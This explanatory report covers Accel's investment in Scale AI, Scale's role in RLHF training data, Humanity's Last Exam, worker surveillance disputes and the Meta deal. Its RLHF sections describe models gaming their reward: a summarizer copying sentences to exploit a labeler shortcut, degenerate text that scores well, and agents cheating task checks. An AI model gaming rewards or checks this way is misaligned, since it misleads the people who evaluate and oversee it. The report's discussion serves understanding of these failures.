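# Accel's investment in Scale AI and Scale's part in training frontier models

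## How Accel came to invest in Scale AI, and its holding up to 2024

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells labeled data, which consists of examples that people have marked, sorted or corrected so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016. In its first two years, customers' software sent Scale raw images or text through an application programming interface (API), and human workers labeled them. Most of the early demand came from developers of self-driving cars, whose software had to learn to tell pedestrians from objects such as windblown plastic bags. Scale began working for chatbot developers later.

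Accel is a venture capital firm founded in 1983. It buys shares in young private companies, hoping that a few will become very large. Its best-known investment is still Facebook, as in the Fortune headline *Why a partner at early Facebook backer Accel grills jobhunters* (2025). Accel led Scale's first sizeable funding round, in 2017, and a $1 billion round in 2024. A year later, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion.

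### The founding and the first deal

Before turning to labeling, the founders planned to build a doctors' concierge service. They took that plan to Y Combinator, a program that coaches start-ups for a few months and takes a small stake in them, in the summer of 2016. Wang, then 19, had left MIT after a year, and Guo had left Carnegie Mellon and worked as a product designer at Quora. Jared Friedman, their adviser at Y Combinator, says in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025) that they "spent most of the first summer just figuring out what to build". Wang recalls in PPC Land's *Alexandr Wang* that he was looking through available web domains one night, found one that suited the idea of "an API for human labor", bought it, and about a week later put the product on Product Hunt, a site where people post new software.

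*Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta’s AI dream team* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customer requests came in so fast that the notifications overheated Lucy Guo's phone. The account comes from Sarah Guo, an investor who lent the founders her pool house and is not related to Lucy Guo.

Wang gave a grander account in Accel's podcast *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on the most powerful technological advancement*, recorded in October 2023, where he traced Scale to student projects at MIT. He said these projects, including a refrigerator camera meant to catch roommates taking his food, persuaded him that data held AI back more than algorithms did. He may well have thought so at MIT, but that does not explain why he and Guo arrived at Y Combinator with a medical idea. Friedman's account also implies that the labeling business was only weeks old when Accel came along.

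Dan Levine, the Accel partner who made the investment, hosted the podcast. He had been through Y Combinator himself with an earlier start-up, Chartio, and had worked at Dropbox. He cold-emailed Wang in 2016. Levine (2024) writes in *Our Continued Partnership with Scale* that Wang "debated ghosting me" but took the meeting. Scale then worked for a while out of Levine's basement in San Francisco, which Levine (2025) describes in *The Next Phase for Scale* as "not very nice, perhaps illegal".

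A start-up whose revenue does not yet cover its costs can raise money by selling new shares, and each such sale is called a funding round. A small early round is usually called a seed round, and later rounds are lettered in order (Series A, Series B and so on). The lead investor negotiates the price, usually buys the most shares, and often asks for a seat on the board of directors. The post-money valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. This is the company's value on paper, including the cash just raised.

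Levine said in Syntax's *Tech Startups and Raising Money with Dan Levine* (2025) that Accel typically puts $1 million to $4 million into a seed round, gets 10% to 15% of the company and takes no board seat. He gave a range of $6 million to $15 million for a traditional Series A in the rare case of well-known founders who have only an idea. A founder who can choose between the two must therefore weigh more money against having an outsider on the board.

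Scale's deal had features of both a seed round and a Series A. In *Announcing Our Series A With Accel*, Wang (2017) put the round at $4.5 million, close to the top of Levine's seed range, but Levine joined the board. Levine's ranges are for 2025, and he says that rounds have grown, so $4.5 million was a more normal Series A in 2017 than it would be now. Wang gave no valuation, so his announcement doesn't show what share of Scale the money bought. At the time, Scale was processing millions of requests a month, and Wang listed self-driving cars, intelligent assistants and voice analytics as the fields it served.

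Accounts of the deal's date differ by almost a year. Levine dates the start of the partnership to August 2016, before Scale had finished Y Combinator, and in his 2024 post he dates the Series A to 2016 as well. Wang announced the round on July 16, 2017. Index Ventures, another venture firm, dated it to May 2017 in an August 2018 press release and named Y Combinator as co-lead with Accel.

According to that release, Scale had raised $22.7 million by August 2018. The 2018 round brought in $18 million and the Series A $4.5 million, which leaves $0.2 million, most of it probably from Y Combinator. Accel therefore cannot have made a sizeable separate investment in 2016. Either Levine and Wang agreed on the deal in August 2016 and closed it the following spring, or Accel paid early and Scale later counted the money as part of the Series A. The second is quite possible, since start-ups often take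 cash first and issue the shares at the next priced round. Levine still seems right that he and Wang knew each other in 2016 (he recalls Wang dressed as a carrot that Halloween), but May 2017 is the better date for the round and July 2017 for its announcement.

### The later rounds

Scale sold shares five more times before the Meta deal.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead | Valuation | Did Accel take part? |
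|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Series B | $18 million | Index Ventures | $90 million | Yes |
| August 2019 | Series C | $100 million | Founders Fund | Above $1 billion | Yes |
| December 2020 | Series D | $155 million | Tiger Global | Above $3.5 billion | Not named |
| April 2021 | Series E | $325 million | Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Tiger Global | $7.3 billion | Not named |
| May 2024 | Series F | $1 billion | Accel | $13.8 billion | Yes, as lead |

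Index Ventures and Scale AI both list Accel among Scale's investors in 2018. The data firm PitchBook estimated Scale's valuation at $90 million, a figure The Information cited a year later. By then Scale's customers included Lyft, Zoox, Nuro and General Motors' Cruise, and its workers had labeled more than 200,000 miles of driving data. The Robot Report's *Scale AI raises $100M Series C for annotation services to train AI* (2019) and Silicon Republic's *Scale AI secures $100m in Series C* (2019) both report that Accel took part in the 2019 round.

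After that, Accel is missing from the lists of investors in Scale's funding rounds for almost five years. Scale's post on the Series D names only the lead investor, Tiger Global, so it doesn't show whether Accel took part. For the Series E, *Data-labeling company Scale AI valued at $7.3 billion with new funding* (Kahn, 2021) does not mention Accel, and neither does Scale's own announcement, *Scale AI’s Series E* (Wang, 2021), which names nine investors. At least five of the nine already held shares: Tiger Global, which had led the Series D, and Coatue, Index, Founders Fund and Y Combinator, which the announcement lists as existing investors. Scale would have had little reason to leave out Accel, its first big backer, if Accel had bought shares, so Accel very probably did not invest in the Series E. Spark Capital and Thrive Capital, two other investors from 2019, also seem not to have taken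 part.

In May 2024 Accel returned to lead Scale AI's $1 billion Series F. Intel Capital's *Scale AI Raises $1 Billion Series F* (2024) gives the terms, and Goldman (2024) reported the deal independently in *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*.

The 2024 round illustrates dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to other people. If the $13.8 billion is a post-money valuation and the whole $1 billion paid for new shares, those shares make up 1 / 13.8, or about 7.2%, of the company. The earlier shares make up the other 92.8%, so an owner of 10% who buys nothing falls to about 9.3%. The value of that stake stays at $1.28 billion, which is 10% of the company's $12.8 billion value before the round and about 9.3% of its $13.8 billion value afterwards.

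The actual dilution was smaller because the deal was a mix of "primary and secondary financing", according to the press release. Primary financing pays for new shares, while secondary financing buys shares from existing owners and dilutes nobody. Scale did not give the split, so 7.2% is an upper limit on the dilution. If half the money had gone on existing shares, the 10% owner would have ended up with about 9.6%.

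By the same arithmetic, Accel lost little of its share by sitting out the 2020 and 2021 rounds. Together, the two rounds would have cut a 10% holding to about 9.1%, while Scale's valuation rose roughly sevenfold from its 2019 level.

Accel's absence from the Series E looks even better when the price is compared with revenue. In 2019 Scale had about $40 million of annual recurring revenue (what customers have committed to pay over the next twelve months), according to The Information, so investors paid about 25 times revenue. In April 2021 Wang told Kahn that Scale was on track for $100 million in a twelve-month period, which makes the Series E price about 73 times revenue. In 2024 he told Goldman that recurring revenue would reach $1.4 billion by the end of the year. On that forecast, Accel led at about 10 times revenue. Using the year-end forecast makes the multiple look low, because Wang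 also said that revenue was tripling each year. That would put revenue at about $470 million at the start of 2024 and the multiple at about 30. Even so, Accel skipped the round with by far the highest multiple and led one where it was much lower. That could be judgment or luck, and Levine gives no reason in either of his posts.

Cory Weinberg of The Information wrote in 2024 that the price that year was "almost certainly too high, whichever formula you use". Weinberg described Scale as mostly doing low-end work that the model developers did not want to do themselves, and investors usually pay a lower multiple for such revenue than for software revenue.

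### Levine on the board

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they approve large decisions such as issuing shares or selling the company. Much of the influence of a venture investor with a minority stake comes from its board seat. Levine told Syntax that venture capitalists have "very few rights", most of them defensive.

Daniel Levine of Accel joined Scale's board with the Series A in 2017, and Mike Volpi of Index Ventures followed in August 2018. Levine introduced himself as a Scale director on a conference panel in October 2021, Scale AI's *The VC Landscape for AI Startups & Advice for Founders* (2021), and Accel's undated profile of him, *Daniel Levine*, also lists the seat. His work on the board is much harder to establish than his membership, because private companies do not publish board minutes.

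Most of what is known comes from Levine and Wang, who gave their accounts years later, while on good terms. Wang said in the 2023 podcast that many investors turned Scale down in one of its funding rounds because the market looked small, and that Levine encouraged him by pointing out that every important company's market had looked small at the start. This is at least consistent with Levine's remarks on the 2021 panel, where he said that he judges a company by its team and its market, spends little time on the market's current size, and counts results so far as half a criterion.

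Levine's claim in June 2025 that Wang "felt like a sure thing" deserves more suspicion. He published it on the day Scale announced Meta's investment, and a year earlier he had credited Wang with seeing possibilities that other people missed, "myself included". The closest thing to a statement from the time is a passage from Accel's 2018 post on the Series B, which Levine quoted in 2024. In it, Accel wrote that AI "could be that next macro-trend" and would spread slowly at first. Accel seems to have been hopeful but unsure how the investment would turn out.

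The only reported board decision concerns the founders. Guo had recruited Wang and was Scale's first chief executive. According to a single unnamed source in Goldman and Garfinkle's article, the two clashed over how each was doing the job, the board sided with Wang, Wang became chief executive, and Guo left in 2018. Guo doesn't remember a contest over the title. She told the reporters that Wang proposed the change after the Series A because he thought "he'd be better as the face of an API company", and that she agreed.

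Both versions may be partly true, since a friendly handover of the title could have come before a less friendly departure. Both also fit the dates, as by August 2018 Index Ventures was calling Wang the chief executive and the company's founder, without mentioning Guo. Until Volpi joined the board that month, Levine was the only outside director Scale had announced, so if the board did choose between the founders after the Series A, he was almost certainly present. There is no record of whether the board voted or how he voted, and neither of his posts about the company mentions Guo.

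## What Scale supplied to the companies training frontier models

By 2019 Scale's freelancers were judging text for OpenAI as well as labeling street scenes for developers of self-driving cars. OpenAI was testing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. RLHF later became a standard step in turning a language model into a chatbot, so Scale could sell such judgments to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models.

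### How human feedback trains a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet. This stage needs no labeling company. It produces a model that continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT:

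1. Paid labelers write the answers they would want the model to give to a set of prompts. OpenAI trains the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and labelers rank them. OpenAI uses the rankings to fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.
3. The main model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read these answers.

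Labelers compare answers because people are bad at giving consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model changed.

The reward model gives each answer to a prompt x a single number, r. For each comparison, training tries to make this loss small:

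−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores one answer at 1.0 and another at 0.2. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model in effect predicts a 69% chance that a labeler will prefer the first answer. If the labeler does, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeler picks the second answer, the difference becomes −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. In both cases training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other, but the push is more than twice as strong when the prediction was wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both wouldn't change it.

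OpenAI had its InstructGPT labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs of answers to train on.

The reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model trained hard enough against it will produce useless text that scores well. OpenAI therefore subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the main model drifts from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without this penalty to write cheerful text, using software to score it, and it produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

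### OpenAI's 2019 study

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. They gave it four tasks: continuing a passage from a book in a positive tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles. Scale's workers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The loss generalized the formula above from two options to four.

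Training on the style tasks worked well with very little data. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons per task to the original 88% of the time for tone and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons did not clearly improve the results.

OpenAI used 60,000 comparisons for each kind of summary, and the resulting model mostly copied. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 of each kind from the original model.

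Labelers preferred the copied summaries even to ones written by people, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, which accuracy alone doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copied sentences because it was quick. If so, the reward model had learned a shortcut taken by Scale's workers, and GPT-2 had then learned to write summaries that scored well by it.

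Scale both found the workers for this study and checked their work. It taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, using OpenAI's instructions and about 100 examples, and collected questions on which they agreed. It then mixed these questions into the freelancers' work as hidden tests and dropped the freelancers who did badly. But OpenAI wanted new labels while the model was still training, so by the time Scale spotted a poor worker, some of that worker's choices might already have gone into the reward model.

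OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with Scale's workers clearly less often, though the paper gives conflicting figures. For tone, it reports 38% in the main text and 44% in an appendix, and for Reddit summaries, 46% and 38%. The main-text figures seem to come from the wrong row of the appendix's table, since they match its figures for agreement among Scale's workers. Ziegler and colleagues thought data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments, and they partly blamed their own demand for speed.

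In one training run, a bug trained the model to produce the text that labelers rated lowest. Labelers followed instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that while the researchers slept. The labelers could see this happening but couldn't stop the run, and Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them a way to do so.

### InstructGPT

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI used the same method to train GPT-3 on almost any kind of request a customer might type. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale and Upwork, a general marketplace for freelancers. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback," the InstructGPT paper, does not give the number hired through each.

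The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. Another 31,000 prompts, used for reinforcement learning, came from OpenAI's customers and needed no human labels. OpenAI's staff tested the applicants, wrote the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. As far as the paper shows, Scale supplied some of the contractors, a smaller role than it had in 2019.

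Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

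To test whether InstructGPT had simply learned the tastes of the people grading it, OpenAI used a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. Both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the test does more to rule out individual quirks than shared ones. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

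The paper's comparison with free data may be its most important part for a company selling human data. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even a version trained only on the 13,000 or so prompts with written answers did slightly better than both. InstructGPT had the advantage of training on prompts like those in the test, but a developer that orders data to suit its own customers is paying for that advantage.

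### Was every major model built on Scale's data?

In May 2024, when Accel led Scale's $1 billion round, Levine wrote that every significant large language model "is now built on top of Scale's data engine". He named OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft as customers and gave no other evidence. Goldman and Garfinkle report that Wang made a slightly weaker claim to Fortune that year, saying this was true of "nearly every major" model.

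The two best-documented customers are OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's papers describe what it bought, at least up to 2022. Meta had used Scale as a data provider since 2019, according to Goldman and Garfinkle. A company statement quoted in RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake* mentions the two companies' joint work "producing data for AI models", but not which models or what kind of data.

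There is less evidence about Scale's work for Anthropic. The OpenAI team that worked with Scale in 2019 later became Anthropic. Goldman and Garfinkle write that Scale continued to work with the team, but they don't say what Scale supplied. Press reports also list Google and Microsoft as clients but give no details.

Most of the leading American developers very probably bought something from Scale. Levine claimed much more than that. By May 2024 Alibaba and DeepSeek had released significant models in China, and it seems very unlikely that either was a customer of a Pentagon contractor whose chief executive was campaigning for America to win the AI race. Wang's "nearly every" is easier to defend if "major" means American.

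The public evidence doesn't show that frontier models were "built on top of" Scale's data. The base of a language model is the text it reads in its first stage of training, and nothing in OpenAI's papers suggests that Scale supplied that text. A developer can also buy data from Scale without depending on it. It may get only a small share of its data from Scale, as OpenAI later said it did, or use the data only for testing. InstructGPT was trained with Scale's help, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether Scale's contractors did most of the labeling or very little of it. Measuring Scale's contribution would require training the same model with and without its data, and no developer has published such a comparison.

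### From labeling to expert problems and tests

OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT labelers to skip answers that they lacked the expertise to judge. That was workable in 2022, but as models improved, a growing share of their mistakes were ones that only a specialist would notice. Scale seems to have recruited more specialists in response. *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) describes thousands of highly educated Europeans training AI on one of Scale's platforms.

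The work has also changed. If an expert writes a hard problem with one checkable answer, a program can grade the model's attempts, and the developer needs neither a reward model nor a person to compare outputs. Agents, which carry out tasks with software, learn in practice environments, such as a copy of an online shop or a company's code, where a program checks whether the agent completed the task. People still have to design the tasks and make sure the agent can't cheat the check. This takes more skill than choosing between two summaries, and each task can be reused many times, so a developer may need fewer people and pay each more.

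By 2025, Scale was also testing and fine-tuning models for customers that included OpenAI, SAP and Toyota, according to Goldman and Garfinkle. Its best-known public test is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which it wrote with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The test was meant to replace older ones on which leading models already scored above 90%.

The exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The organizers tested every question on several leading models and generally rejected those the models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who cut them to the final set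 in two rounds.

This filter explains much of the exam's early reputation for difficulty. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and the best model tested, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design, and thought models might pass 50% by the end of that year.

Some of the exam's official answers are also in doubt. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. If the 15.4% estimate is right, a model that always gave the experts' answer would score about 85%, so differences between models above that level mean little.

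Scale has a possible conflict of interest because it sells training data to companies whose models it tests. If it sold a customer problems that resemble the test, the customer's model would score higher without a matching rise in general ability. Scale also gains when a test makes models look weak, since a company whose model does poorly in chemistry has a reason to buy chemistry data. Wang was one of the exam's three senior authors while running Scale. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to have Scale's labelers grade a model that Scale's labelers had trained. There is no public evidence that Scale has rigged a test, but buyers comparing models have good reason to ask who wrote the questions.

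Phan and colleagues describe one safeguard, a set of questions that the organizers keep private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones. This safeguard works against a developer that cheats but would do little against a supplier that had seen both sets. The involvement of the Center for AI Safety and so many outside contributors is probably better protection against such a supplier.

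### The workers and their complaints

Scale recruits and manages its freelancers mainly through two subsidiary platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Estimates of their number vary. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Scale, put it at roughly 60,000 in June 2025, while Global Finance gives more than 100,000. In October 2026 Reuters reported more than 900,000 on Outlier alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). The last figure probably counts everyone who has signed up, including people who rarely or never get work. Scale itself had about 1,500 employees in mid-2025, according to RTÉ.

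The American disputes are about pay and legal status. In the United States, employees have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay, but independent contractors do not. The Labor Department opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Scale was classifying and paying its workers lawfully, and closed it in May 2025. Goldman and Garfinkle report no finding, so the closure doesn't settle whether Scale had complied. Two lawsuits brought by Danas's firm were still pending in June 2025.

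A little evidence points the other way. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the InstructGPT contractors anonymously, and 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that their pay was fair. But about half of the contractors did not reply, and the team was small, carefully chosen and partly from Upwork, so the survey is weak evidence about the typical worker on Remotasks.

The dispute in Europe is about surveillance. On October 17, 2026, Bech-Nielsen covered a report that Outlier monitors its European workers with 16 trackers, which record screen activity, mouse movements and interactions on social media. Workers must also submit face scans through Persona, an identity verification company part-owned by Founders Fund, the firm that led Scale's 2019 funding round.

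Ten days later the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Noyb says that the platform uses up to 19 trackers and records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, the Paris research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Noyb also objects to repeated identity checks and, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), to unanswered requests for personal data. It wants the regulators to fine Scale and examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

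Scale rejected the allegations on October 28, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of November 3, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

Scale has a reason to check on its workers, because a developer that pays for a chemist's reasoning wants to know that a chemist wrote it, not a chatbot or someone using a borrowed account. That could justify an identity check, but it is a much weaker argument for recording social media activity. Scale's appeal to consent may not be enough either, because European law counts consent only when people give it freely, and a freelancer who refuses the face scan cannot work on Outlier.

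## The terms of Meta's 2025 investment and what Accel received

Meta already owned a small stake in Scale, having bought half a million shares in the 2024 round that Accel led, according to Goldman and Garfinkle. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired Alexandr Wang. Most of the money went directly to Scale's existing shareholders, and Accel was one of the largest.

### From $5 billion to $14.3 billion

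Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approached Wang in April 2025, the month Meta released its Llama 4 model, which many in the industry called a flop. Zuckerberg invited Wang to his houses in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto and proposed that he join Meta, but Wang resisted. A source familiar with the talks told Goldman and Garfinkle that Wang would leave Scale only if the deal gave Scale's investors an immediate and worthwhile gain.

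In early May Zuckerberg suggested investing $5 billion, and Wang countered with $20 billion, according to TheFly's summary of Cory Weinberg's reporting. The $5 billion would have bought non-voting shares. On June 10 The Information reported that the two sides had agreed on $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale. Scale announced the deal two days later. Most outlets put the price at $14.3 billion, while Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), puts it at $14.35 billion.

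People close to Wang told Goldman and Garfinkle that the terms showed his commitment to his investors and employees. The terms also made Wang very rich, since press reports valued his stake at $5 billion, so his condition doesn't reveal much about his motives. But the condition mattered greatly to Accel. If Meta had simply hired Wang, Accel would have received no cash and been left with shares in a company that had lost its founder.

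Dan Levine of Accel and Mike Volpi, who had joined Scale's board for Index Ventures, reportedly helped negotiate for the board. Both firms had reason to want cash. Venture funds usually promise to return money to their own investors within about ten years, and Accel's first investment in Scale was eight years old. The price was also attractive. Scale had just announced a tender offer, an organized chance for shareholders to sell, at a valuation of $25 billion, and Meta's price was about 17% higher.

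### How the cash reached shareholders

Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, which implies a valuation of about $29.2 billion. Scale passed most of the money on to shareholders, including employees with vested shares, whereas in an ordinary funding round the company keeps the cash and spends it on growth. *New details emerge on Meta’s $14.3B deal for Scale* (Bort, 2025) reports that investors received dividends and did not sell their shares to Meta.

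Scale's existing investors kept all their shares, but Meta's new shares cut their percentage ownership by about half. In economic terms, every shareholder sold about half of its holding. Investors often said they had kept everything they owned, which was true of the number of shares. Scroll.media's *Toloka Syndicate* likewise says the Ukrainian investment syndicate Toloka.vc still had "its full stake". If an investor owned 10% of Scale before the deal and Scale paid out the whole $14.3 billion, the investor would receive $1.43 billion and its ownership would fall to 5.1%. Selling 49% of the holding to Meta would have produced the same result.

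Scale AI's *Form 8937*, a tax document that tells shareholders how to treat a payment, puts the amount at $16.8586 per common share on June 12, 2025. None of it counted as a taxable dividend, because under American tax law dividends come only from a company's profits, and Scale expected to have none left to cover the payment. The money counted first as a return of what the shareholder had paid for the shares, and anything beyond that as a capital gain. Someone who had bought at $10 a share would have a taxable gain of about $6.86 a share, while someone who had bought at $17 would owe nothing for the time being.

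The size of the whole dividend is less certain. Press reports put it at $12.8 billion, which would leave about $1.5 billion of Meta's payment unexplained. In its filing for the second quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) recorded only $13.79 billion "of the total consideration" as an investment in Scale, so about half a billion of the unexplained money may have paid for the people Meta hired or for data rather than for shares. Semafor described the investment as partly an advance payment for data collection. Scale may have kept the other $1 billion or so.

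### What Meta got besides shares

Weinberg later reported in The Information that Meta, after agreeing to a high price, pressed for more in return. Most of the extra terms protect Meta, and nearly all of them are known only from unnamed sources.

Meta will buy at least $500 million of data a year from Scale for five years, or at least $2.5 billion in total, according to Goldman and Garfinkle's source. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts Scale's 2025 revenue at just under $1 billion, so the guarantee covers about half of Scale's annual sales at that level. This guarantee is worth a lot to the remaining shareholders, including Accel.

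The Chinese technology site 36Kr, summarizing reporting by The Information, reports that Meta has priority if Scale is sold before the end of 2027. Such clauses usually let one investor collect its money before the others. If this one covers Meta's full $14.3 billion, a sale at $15 billion would leave $0.7 billion for everyone else. Accel would get about $130 million of that, compared with $1.4 billion if all owners shared the proceeds in proportion to their stakes.

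Goldman and Garfinkle report that if Wang leaves Meta, each of Meta's shares in Scale converts into 1.5 shares. For every 100 Scale shares, Meta's 49 would become 73.5, out of a new total of 124.5. Meta's ownership would rise to 59%, and every other owner's percentage would fall by about a fifth. This is an odd way to retain an employee, because most of the loss would fall on owners who have no say in whether Wang stays. Wang would bear some of it through his own shares. 36Kr's digest describes the clause differently, so the exact trigger is uncertain.

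Meta described its stake in Scale AI as non-voting in its filing, which is the best evidence because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such documents. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) also describes the stake as non-voting. Newcomer's *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI* reports, from a person familiar with the terms, that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously controlled the company. A non-voting stake has no votes to transfer, so Newcomer's source may have described an earlier draft, or a separate arrangement that gave Wang more votes.

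According to the filing, Meta also does not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. This is an accounting term, and the usual test starts from the investor's share of votes, so a company can own 49% of another without meeting it. In the everyday sense of the words, the claim is hard to accept, because Meta became the owner of nearly half of Scale and a guaranteed customer, and it employed Wang, who stayed on Scale's board.

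### Accel's return

Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Backer Accel Set for $2.5 Billion Windfall on Meta Deal* (2025) calls Accel the biggest winner among the venture firms. The $2.5 billion figure comes from one unnamed person, and Accel declined to comment. The other inputs in the table, Accel's share and its cost, come from press reports that neither Accel nor Scale has confirmed.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
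|---|---|---|
| Accel's share before the deal | 18.5% | Press reports |
| Accel's total cost | About $350 million | Press reports |
| Cash Accel expected | More than $2.5 billion | One unnamed source |
| Cash, if Scale paid out all $14.3 billion | $2.65 billion | 18.5% × $14.3 billion |
| Cash, if Scale paid out $12.8 billion | $2.37 billion | 18.5% × $12.8 billion |
| Cash as a multiple of cost | 6.8 to 7.6 | The two cash estimates ÷ $350 million |
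| Accel's share after the deal | 9.4% | 18.5% × 51% |
| Value of that share at Meta's price | About $2.75 billion | 9.4% × $29.2 billion |

The figures are close but don't quite match. To get more than $2.5 billion from a $12.8 billion dividend, Accel would have needed at least 19.5% of the shares. Either its share was a little higher than reported, the dividend was larger, or the source rounded up. A reasonable central estimate is that Accel received seven times its investment in cash.

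Adding the remaining shares at Meta's price would take the total to around 15 times, but that figure is much less reliable because Meta was paying for Wang as well as for Scale, and a later buyer of Scale's shares would not get Wang. A valuation of $29.2 billion is also about 29 times the revenue that Forbes reports for 2025. However, Meta has not marked the stake down. Its total write-downs on this class of private investments were $624 million on March 31, 2026, the same as before the deal, according to Meta (2026). But Meta itself decides whether to mark the stake down, and it has few share sales to go by.

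Most of Accel's payout belongs to the pension funds, universities and others who invest in its funds. Venture partners commonly take 20% to 30% of the profit, though Accel's rate for these funds is not public.

### Why the early money earned most of it

Every share received about the same cash, so the return depended almost entirely on what the owner had paid.

Index Ventures bought in at a valuation of roughly $90 million in 2018. A dividend of $12.8 billion is 142 times that valuation. Later funding rounds diluted the 2018 shares by up to a quarter, so the cash return is roughly 100 times the investment, or slightly less after counting shares issued to employees.

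RIT Capital Partners' *Scale AI, Inc* shows how quickly the cash return fell for later investors. RIT, a British investment trust, bought in April 2021, when Scale was worth $7.3 billion, and got back about 1.7 times its money in cash. By the same calculation, buyers in the $13.8 billion round of May 2024 received roughly 0.9 to 1.0 times what they had paid. Recovering roughly all their money after a year while keeping their shares was a good result, but not one that would make a venture firm's reputation.

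Toloka.vc bought in October 2024 and did slightly better. It invested $2 million and received a payout of 112.2% of that, according to InVenture's *Toloka.vc Announces Dividend Payout from Scale.com Investment Made in October 2024*. It may have bought at a discount to the May price, or the estimate for the May buyers may be too low, because valuations usually include stock options and unvested shares that would not have received the dividend. InVenture also quotes an annual return of 139%, which must include the value of the shares Toloka.vc still holds. The cash alone works out at about 19% a year.

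How Accel split its $350 million between the rounds is not public, but the split can't change the main conclusion. If Accel had spent the entire sum in 2024 and done as well as Toloka.vc, it would have received about $390 million. Even on the lower estimate of Accel's payout, nearly $2 billion more must have come from shares it bought earlier. Accel very probably bought most of those shares between 2017 and 2019, before Scale had a significant chatbot business.

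Leading the 2024 round was an ordinary investment for Accel, though it may have helped indirectly by keeping Accel's ownership percentage up and its relationship with Wang close. Weinberg also notes in *The Investors Set to Win Big From Meta's Scale AI Deal* that Accel had been an early investor in both Meta and Scale.

### Hiring the founder without buying the company

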